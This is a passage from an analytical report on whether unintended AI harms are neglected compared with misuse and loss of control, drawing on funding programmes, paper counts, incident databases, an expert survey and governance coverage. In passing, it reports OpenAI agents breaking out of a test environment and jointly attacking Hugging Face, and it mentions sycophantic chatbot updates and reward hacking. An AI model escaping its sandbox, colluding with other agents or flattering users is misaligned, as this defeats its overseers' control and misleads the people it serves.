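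The stated priorities suggest that most of this money goes to misuse and loss of control. Exceptions include the OpenAI Foundation's interest in young people and its separate programme on AI's economic effects. But a list of "AI safety" funders is bound to understate spending on unintended consequences. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation all supported Strauss and colleagues' research on deployed AI, and none is on Manifund's list of 13.

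Even with a complete list, it would be hard to divide the grants by risk. Open Philanthropy (2025), since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas in its call for technical safety research. One of its favourites, "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment", combines a method malicious users rely on with a possible cause of loss of control.

Company research presents the same difficulty. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by research approach, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

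| Research approach | Papers | Main category of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 | Several |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Several |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Several |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Several |
| Power-seeking, honesty and deliberately misaligned test models | 7 | Loss of control |
| Removing dangerous skills | 2 | Misuse |
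| Safety by design | 2 | Several |
| Multi-agent safety; controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | Loss of control |

On this reading, only nine of the 80 papers clearly belong to one category. The largest group is also the most commercially useful, because human feedback makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer.

The zeros in the last row are striking because, two years later, OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study interactions between AI systems, but Google DeepMind has since joined Schmidt Sciences and other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. Applications closed in August 2026, less than a month after the breach became public, so the funders had probably planned the programme before it.

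Delaney and colleagues left out research on systems already in use, which excluded much of the work on unintended consequences. Strauss and colleagues included such research in their study of 1,178 safety and reliability papers, published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that the companies were concentrating more on work done before release and giving less attention to bias.

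They also searched all the generative AI papers from these institutions for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of them. Six company papers and 16 university papers were about effects on behaviour, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

These figures don't separate the three categories either. The keywords for misinformation included phishing, which is misuse, and those for behaviour included reward hacking. Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk for the gaps, but they didn't test either explanation. Companies did devote a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety than universities, 16% against 12%. The data also end a month before the GPT-4o update, so they can't show whether the chatbot scandals changed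 anything.

Funding may explain part of the summit case, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences helped pay for the British institute's alignment grants. But it doesn't fit the chatbot case, in which users, families and lawyers drew attention to the problem with no sign of a large grant programme behind them.

Funding sometimes follows attention instead. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, the AI training company Mercor announced a $5 million safety fund whose areas of interest included "sandbox escape". The same month, the Future of Life Institute updated its programme for people who make videos and other content about AI to prioritise loss of control, among other subjects. But the breach can't explain all the growth in funding that year, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had closed applications for its main round in April,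 before the breach.

### When the label changes

A category's share can also change because people start using a word differently. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea that the meanings of words for harm tend to expand over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It later came to include new kinds of behaviour, such as online abuse (horizontal creep), and milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act (vertical creep).

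Fearnley and Habli think the meaning of "safety" has expanded both horizontally and vertically. In traditional safety engineering, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. People who discuss AI safety now also use the word for systemic injustice and existential risk, which is horizontal creep, and for emotional wellbeing, which is vertical creep.

Suppose researchers publish 100 "AI safety" papers a year, 60 on loss of control and 40 on misuse. Others publish 50 on bias and wellbeing, which everyone calls ethics. If people start calling those 50 papers safety too, the share for loss of control falls from 60% to 40% and the share for misuse from 40% to 27%, even though nobody has changed what they work on.

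Definitions of AI safety differ enough to affect comparisons of attention. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm, which would exclude misuse. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, partly because this brings in bias, misinformation and privacy, which the field has treated as marginal. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers had overtaken ethics papers at AI conferences, but this result would largely disappear under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, because most of the ethics papers would count as safety papers.

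According to Fearnley and Habli, the British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit covered societal harms, including bias and disruption to jobs, alongside misuse and loss of control. The summit prioritized only misuse and loss of control.

Relabelling explains part of what happened to the British institute, whose name changed more than its work on loss of control did. It can't explain the changes in the expert reports, which used the same three groups in every edition but dropped whole sections in 2026. It also can't explain lawsuits or pauses in training.

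The evidence for concept creep is also fairly thin. Fearnley and Habli quote examples of broad usage but don't count how often people used the word in each sense over time. They compare AI safety more with traditional engineering than with its own past. Existential risk was already prominent in debates about AI safety a decade ago, so including it broadens the term only by engineers' standards. Their argument is stronger for mental wellbeing, which had no section in the expert reports until 2026.

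A new label can eventually change what people work on, because the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and who advises governments. Coefficient Giving, in its 2026 call for founders of new AI safety organisations, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks. An applicant who studies bias therefore has a reason to describe the work differently or choose another subject.

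### Is attention a fixed sum?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the causal steps behind this claim. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worries about extinction, and more investment wouldn't necessarily make anyone less concerned about bias. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation.

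Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks draws people's attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

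In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each harm. In the second, they rated how likely the harm was and how serious it would be, and in the third they rated all three.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

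One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment found a non-significant rise of 0.11 points. The margin of error implied by its reported *p*-value is about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of up to about 0.2 points is still plausible, but a fall of 0.42 is not.

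The experiments measured the effect of reading a few headlines once, so they can't show what years of coverage would do. They also don't compare this report's three categories, because Hoes and Gilardi grouped misinformation, which is often misuse, with bias and job losses as immediate harms.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, which leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

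The difference comes from the rating scales. A participant could give every risk ten out of ten, but a manager with 20 researchers can't assign all 20 to every risk. The first two experiments also asked for rankings, which do force people to choose, but the article bases its conclusion about distraction on the separate ratings.

There may also have been little public attention to divert from extinction risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in November 2025 that messages about extinction had not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rose when people heard about harms to daily life, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Researchers and officials respond to different pressures than the public does, so extinction could still dominate their agendas while most voters worried about work.

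Budgets involve more direct trade-offs, although they can grow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, but it recommended $63 million after a second donor joined. Even in the larger round, money recommended for one applicant was not available to the others.

Staff time is harder to expand than money. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding in that area, and that the organisation had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. When grantmakers are scarce, one who spends a month on proposals about loss of control has a month less for proposals about anything else, however much money is available.

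In these cases, attention rarely moved directly from one risk category to another. The Paris summit comes closest, because governments dropped misuse and loss of control from their declaration while writing more about jobs and energy. The 2026 expert report has fewer pages on unintended consequences than before, but no more on misuse or loss of control.

Legislative time is also limited, but in 2025 California's legislators passed a bill on catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots, and the governor signed them in consecutive months.

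## Whether unintended consequences are neglected

California's legislators addressed both catastrophic AI risks and companion chatbots in 2025. Either subject could still be neglected, meaning that it gets less attention than is warranted by the severity and likelihood of its harms and the chances of reducing them.

One way to apply this definition is to estimate what one more researcher would achieve. Her expected contribution is roughly the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size and by the fraction of it that she could prevent. Suppose that over the next decade one danger has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and another will certainly kill 2,000. The expected deaths are 10,000 and 2,000, so the first danger looks more important. But if she could remove one ten-thousandth of the first danger or one hundredth of the second, she would save one life on average by working on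 the first and 20 by working on the second. Existing attention matters because the first few people to study a problem tend to find the easy improvements, which reduces the fraction of the harm that each later researcher can prevent.

Nobody seems to have measured all three quantities (harm, attention and how much harm further work would prevent) for the main categories of AI risk. There are counts of past harm, expert estimates of future harm and several measures of attention, but very little evidence on the last quantity.

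### Intended and unintended incidents

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from published frameworks, classifies them by intent, which is close to the distinction between misuse and unintended consequences. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, uses the same variable. An incident is "intentional" if the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" if the harm was unexpected, for example because incomplete training data made a system biased. Cases where the intent is unclear are labelled "other".

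In a July 2026 copy of the database, 560 of the 988 classified incidents (57%) were labelled unintentional, 416 (42%) intentional and 12 (1%) other. These figures don't quite measure unintended consequences, meaning harm that nobody sought. Harm that a company foresaw but didn't want could count as intentional because it was an expected outcome. Software assigned the labels, and the totals don't show how it labelled such cases.

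Most of the unintentional incidents are probably malfunctions. The most common type of incident in the database, with 253 cases, involves a system that wasn't capable or robust enough for its task. Unfair discrimination accounts for 115 and false information for 105. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, mention a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, and a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman, after 11 rows of men, was a Barbie doll. Loss of control hardly affects the totals, because without the robustness failures, the domain that includes AI systems pursuing their own goals has only eight incidents. Effects on users and diffuse social effects are also rare. If each incident belongs to one domain, the two domains that cover these effects contain about 40 incidents in total, or 4%.

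The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the research group behind the repository, found that intentional incidents, or misuse, rose as a proportion of the total every year from 2021 to 2025. The share of fraud and scams grew, while that of robustness failures shrank. By November 2026, the group put the intentional share of all reported incidents at about half. Reaching exactly half would have taken 156 more incidents than the July total, all of them intentional, so the two sources probably also classify some of the same incidents differently.

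Tools for generating video, voices and images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. An increase in deepfake scams would lower the share of malfunctions even if the number of malfunctions stayed the same, so the trend doesn't mean that AI systems malfunction less often than they used to.

### Harm that never becomes news

People submit incidents to the database mostly on the basis of press reports, and journalists need a specific event. When someone uses a deepfake to cheat an immigrant out of her savings, there is a date, a victim and a video, whereas loss of skill leaves no such details. In the Polish colonoscopy study, researchers compared figures and found that the detection rate had fallen by six percentage points. If AI caused the whole fall, that would mean 600 missed patients in every 10,000 examinations. None of them would have known that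 anything had gone wrong, so without the comparison there would have been no incident to report.

Rao and colleagues make the same point about harm to society as a whole, which takes longer to appear and is harder to trace to a cause. The 4% share is therefore a poor estimate of how much harm of this kind AI causes. The database also undercounts some malfunctions and some misuse, since a chatbot's wrong answer about a train time is too ordinary to make the news and fraud victims may be too embarrassed to talk to reporters. The database's omissions clearly lower the count of slow effects, but it is hard to tell how they change the overall balance between intended and unintended harm.

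An incident also counts once whatever its size. The Barbie doll and a fatal accident each add one to the total.

### What 272 experts expected

Experts can estimate harms that newspapers have not reported. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries using the Delphi method. In this method, participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

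Participants rated only the risks they had expertise in, out of 24 types from the MIT repository. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something like the global collapse of democracy. They gave one set of answers assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, and another assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

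Without those efforts, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column is an interpretation.

| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Misuse, loss of control or malfunction |
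| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Structural, so it can lead to any of the three |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Misuse |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Diffuse social effect |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Malfunction |

Unintended harm's place in this ranking can be read as high or low, and only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The margin of error runs from 12% to 25% for a catastrophe from power centralization and from 15% to 28% for one from weapons and cyberattacks, so the survey can't show which is worse. An AI pursuing its own goals, the type of risk closest to loss of control, came out at about 17%, but participants answered eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

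Even with mitigations, five risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons, inequality and unemployment, power centralization, and environmental harm. The last three are diffuse social effects.

There are good reasons to think these percentages are too high. Some participants nominated themselves, and everyone rated their own specialism, which people may well consider unusually dangerous. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm.

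The financial threshold works especially poorly for diffuse effects. Because $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, a slight fall in wages across many countries could be rated as severe as a million deaths. The scale also describes this level as economic collapse, and participants may have differed over whether to follow that description or the dollar figure.

The severity scale probably makes effects on users look less serious than they are. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the concern may reflect recent publicity, or something the scale doesn't measure. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, discrimination and loss of privacy. A suicide would count as physical harm, but loneliness, dependence and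 doctors' loss of skill don't clearly fit any of the ten.

The survey provides little evidence on tractability, since Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work. Participants' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were about 39% lower with mitigations for power centralization and 43% lower for weapons and cyberattacks. This difference doesn't suggest that they thought the risk from power centralization was much harder to reduce. But they had only a one-sentence description of the mitigations and may have imagined very different policies.

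### Where the attention goes

When developers write about risk at all, they concentrate on malfunctions. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards, the short documents that accompany published AI models, from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 9,668, about 2%, contained any substantive discussion of risk. In almost 53,000 others, the developer had left the template's risk section unchanged.

They compared these developers' statements with 967 researcher-identified risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository and 869 cases from the incident database. In the first row of the table, the researchers' figure is the remainder after subtracting the others.

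| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failure | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Harm to society and the environment | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues concluded that developers and researchers both had a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. If they are right, the case that misuse is neglected is stronger than the case for most unintended harms. But they measured attention against reported incidents, which are a much better guide to fraud than to unemployment. They acknowledged this limitation for slower harms and described researchers' greater interest in those harms as forward-looking.

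The figures for developers should also be read with caution, because many people who publish on Hugging Face are adapting someone else's model and often copy its risk section too. They may know that a model handles long texts badly without knowing who will become dependent on it. The largest companies know more about their users, but there are few technical papers on addiction and loss of skill, which suggests that the companies' published research has a similar gap.

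Legislators and officials also give more attention to malfunctions than to social effects. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well around 1,000 laws, proposals and other governance documents covered each of the 24 risks. The documents came from AGORA, a collection maintained by CSET. In a pilot that CSET helped to run, the researchers chose the model by testing five on six documents and comparing the results with those of six human reviewers.

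| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from interactions between AI systems |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralization |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Three of the five least-covered risks are diffuse social effects. Two of those, power centralization and environmental harm, are also among the five risks that experts thought would still have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after mitigations. This overlap is better evidence of neglect than low coverage alone, because it reflects an estimate of harm as well as the amount of attention.

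The evidence is far from conclusive. Most of the documents are American, and many are only proposals. The software tended to overrate documents that used the language of governance, which may explain why "governance failure" ranked so high. A competition law that doesn't mention AI wouldn't be in the collection, even if a regulator could use it to break up an AI company. Governments have overlooked other kinds of harm too. Interactions between AI systems, which were central to the Hugging Face breach, were also near the bottom of the list.

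In the news, by contrast, harm to society is prominent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* identified 12,385 articles about negative effects of AI on English-language sites in six countries, from January 2022 to October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common subject overall, and its share ranged from 25% of articles from Israel to 45% of those from South Africa. That overall ranking depends heavily on the United States, which supplied nearly two-thirds of the sample. Misuse was the most common subject in articles from Britain, Australia, India and Israel.

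Journalists' priorities also differed from researchers', with misinformation more prominent in the news than in the research documents behind the MIT repository, where it ranked last of seven domains. Both groups may have given little space to effects on users, but the evidence is clearer for journalists, because only 9.3% of the articles covered overreliance or loss of agency, the smallest share for any domain. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about doctors accepting an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, and right-leaning ones wrote more about loneliness. The sample ends before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update and families began to sue, so a newer one would probably contain more coverage of these effects.

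### No culprit, no test and no owner

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people look for the last link in a causal chain. If they do, they will pay too little attention to harm that has no last link, however large it becomes. A fraud has a victim who can complain and a culprit the police can look for. But a graduate who applies for 60 junior jobs and hears nothing doesn't know whether AI had anything to do with it, and the 60 employers may not know either, since each only decided to hire one fewer person.

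Developers are also unlikely to discover such harm before release, because no test of a model will show how many graduates employers will turn away. This makes it hard to set a limit on the harm, and without one, nobody has to act when it grows.

It is often unclear who should act. Participants in Saeri and colleagues' survey assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Sharing responsibility can provide several layers of protection, but Saeri and colleagues warn that it may also result in no one taking responsibility. On power centralization, for example, developers can say that competition is a matter for governments, whose own AI documents seldom cover it. One participant said that the companies building AI are often in the best position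 to capture its benefits, which gives them little reason to raise the subject.

This argument works better for jobs and market power than for chatbot dependence, because a chatbot has an owner that decides how to train it and can see how long people use it. But the owner may profit from the harmful behaviour.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for a narrower plan

Shah and colleagues gave the most explicit defence of leaving work on unintended harm to others. Their technical plan for Google DeepMind divides AI risks into four areas by the remedy they need, and covers only two of them, misuse and misalignment. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system does something it knows its developer didn't intend. The other two areas are mistakes, where the system doesn't realise it is causing harm, and structural risks, where no single person or system is at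 fault.

The paper by Shah and colleagues also covers only harm severe enough to affect humanity significantly. Developers can learn from smaller failures, but they can't wait for harm on that scale before deciding how to prevent it. Shah and colleagues wrote that other risks were also important but needed a different approach.

Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Neither the AI nor anyone else is trying to defeat the engineers' precautions, so ordinary precautions should work. Developers can make the system more capable, release it in stages, have a separate program check its actions, and keep it away from extremely high-stakes decisions. Shah and colleagues note that good practice already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, but concede that this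 is partly because they set such a high bar for "severe".

They set structural risks aside because each one tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create. They thought their technical work would still help, because if developers learn to train a model to follow any given rule reliably, a government can then decide what the rule should be.

This is a sensible plan for one company's engineers. A specialist in detecting deceptive models has no particular skill in labour policy, so moving her to it would probably achieve little. The reasoning about mistakes also holds up well for disasters. It applies less to smaller harms, because a fault that never threatens humanity can still ruin many people's credit applications.

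The four areas also leave a gap, though Shah and colleagues said they weren't exhaustive. A "mistake" must consist of a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm. Suppose an AI tool marks every tumour correctly for five years, and the doctors who use it forget how to find tumours themselves. The tool has made no mistake, nobody has misused it, and it isn't pursuing an aim of its own. One could call the loss of skill structural if competition had forced hospitals to buy the tool, but a single hospital could cause it by itself. Sycophancy fits the four areas better, because Shah and colleagues define misalignment broadly enough to include a bias that a model picked up in training.

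### The work that other fields do

Much of the research on harms that AI safety researchers set aside is called AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025. The ethics papers dealt with injustice and with harm that AI was already doing, while the safety papers were mostly about anticipating risks from new capabilities. Both groups also covered subjects such as transparency and weak governance.

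Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took every ethics paper from two conferences but gathered the safety papers from an existing collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so the nearly equal totals don't mean that the two fields are the same size. Still, the 1,775 papers from the two conferences are enough to show that a count limited to AI safety would miss a large body of work on bias.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics rarely discuss each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the papers and classed 95.4% as "disengaged" from the tensions between safety and ethics. Only 59 tried to build on both. They describe the disengagement as deliberate, but a paper on biased hiring software could get the lowest score just by not mentioning safety research, and most papers in any field don't discuss neighbouring fields. It would be more worrying if problems on the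 boundary were neglected because each side assumed the other was dealing with them. This may have happened to sycophancy for a while, since safety researchers studied it as a flaw in training and few of them asked how it affected users.

Other fields have taken up some of the remaining work. Economists have compared employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, doctors have measured their colleagues' loss of skill, and state attorneys general have used consumer law against OpenAI. None of them needed a new category of AI risk to start this work. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the expert survey, takes a similar approach to structural problems, recommending competition policy and labour protections alongside technical measures.

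These fields are at a serious disadvantage because the companies hold the data. OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of emotional attachment by examining their conversations, whereas a university psychologist has to recruit a few hundred people and ask them. Leaving the study of effects on users to outside researchers makes sense only if developers give them access to enough data to do it.

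### Malfunctions

Malfunctions as a whole are not neglected. They dominate what developers write about risk, and robustness is one of the subjects that governance documents cover most. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix them, because customers who keep getting wrong answers will stop paying. The experts' high rating for false information shows that a lot of harm may remain, which is a reason to continue the work but not evidence that too few people are doing it.

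Bias is a partial exception, because researchers have studied it heavily and tests for it are easy to run. But within a few weeks of each other in early 2025, Britain's institute excluded bias from its work and the EU code's drafters took it off their main list. Both could have had the newest models tested for bias before release, but they chose not to require or carry out those tests. For the most capable models, enforcement is lacking more than knowledge is.

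### Effects on users

Technical researchers and developers probably neglect effects on users. Overreliance and loss of agency made up 0.6% of the risks in developers' model cards, and hardly any papers at the main technical conferences in 2025 dealt with cognitive or mental health.

The case is weak on the size of the harm. Nobody has shown that chatbots cause mental illness, and the experts ranked overreliance near the bottom for severity, though their scale was badly suited to it. Tractability partly makes up for this uncertainty. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic model quickly once it decided to, and developers can change how much weight users' approval has in training. Few measures against biological weapons are as quick or cheap. A long trial of the effects of heavy use would also cost little relative to the number of people it could inform, and if it found no lasting harm, researchers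 could safely move on to other risks.

Courts and legislatures now pay attention to the subject, but they focus mainly on children and people in crisis. Apart from the states' allegations about critical thinking, hardly anyone in public life has addressed the gradual loss of skill among healthy adults, which remains the most overlooked part of this category.

### Diffuse social effects

Job loss gets plenty of attention. The news regularly covers it, economists study it, and the AP-NORC poll found strong public support for protecting workers. Inequality and unemployment were also not among the five risks that governance documents covered least. Governments may still not do enough about job loss, and people who agree that a problem is serious often disagree about the remedy.

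Concentration of power is more likely to be neglected. Experts rated it about as severe as cyberattacks and weapons, but few governance documents cover it, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped its section on market concentration, and company frameworks leave it out. It may not always be unintended, since a firm can set out to dominate a market. When it is deliberate, the gap is harder to excuse because someone can be held responsible. The pattern is similar for environmental harm, but the evidence is weaker because it rests on the opinions of 34 people, and the subject has had its own coalition since early 2025.

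More AI safety research would do little for any of these problems. A funder worried about the concentration of power, for example, would probably achieve more by paying for competition lawyers than by paying for another test of a model.
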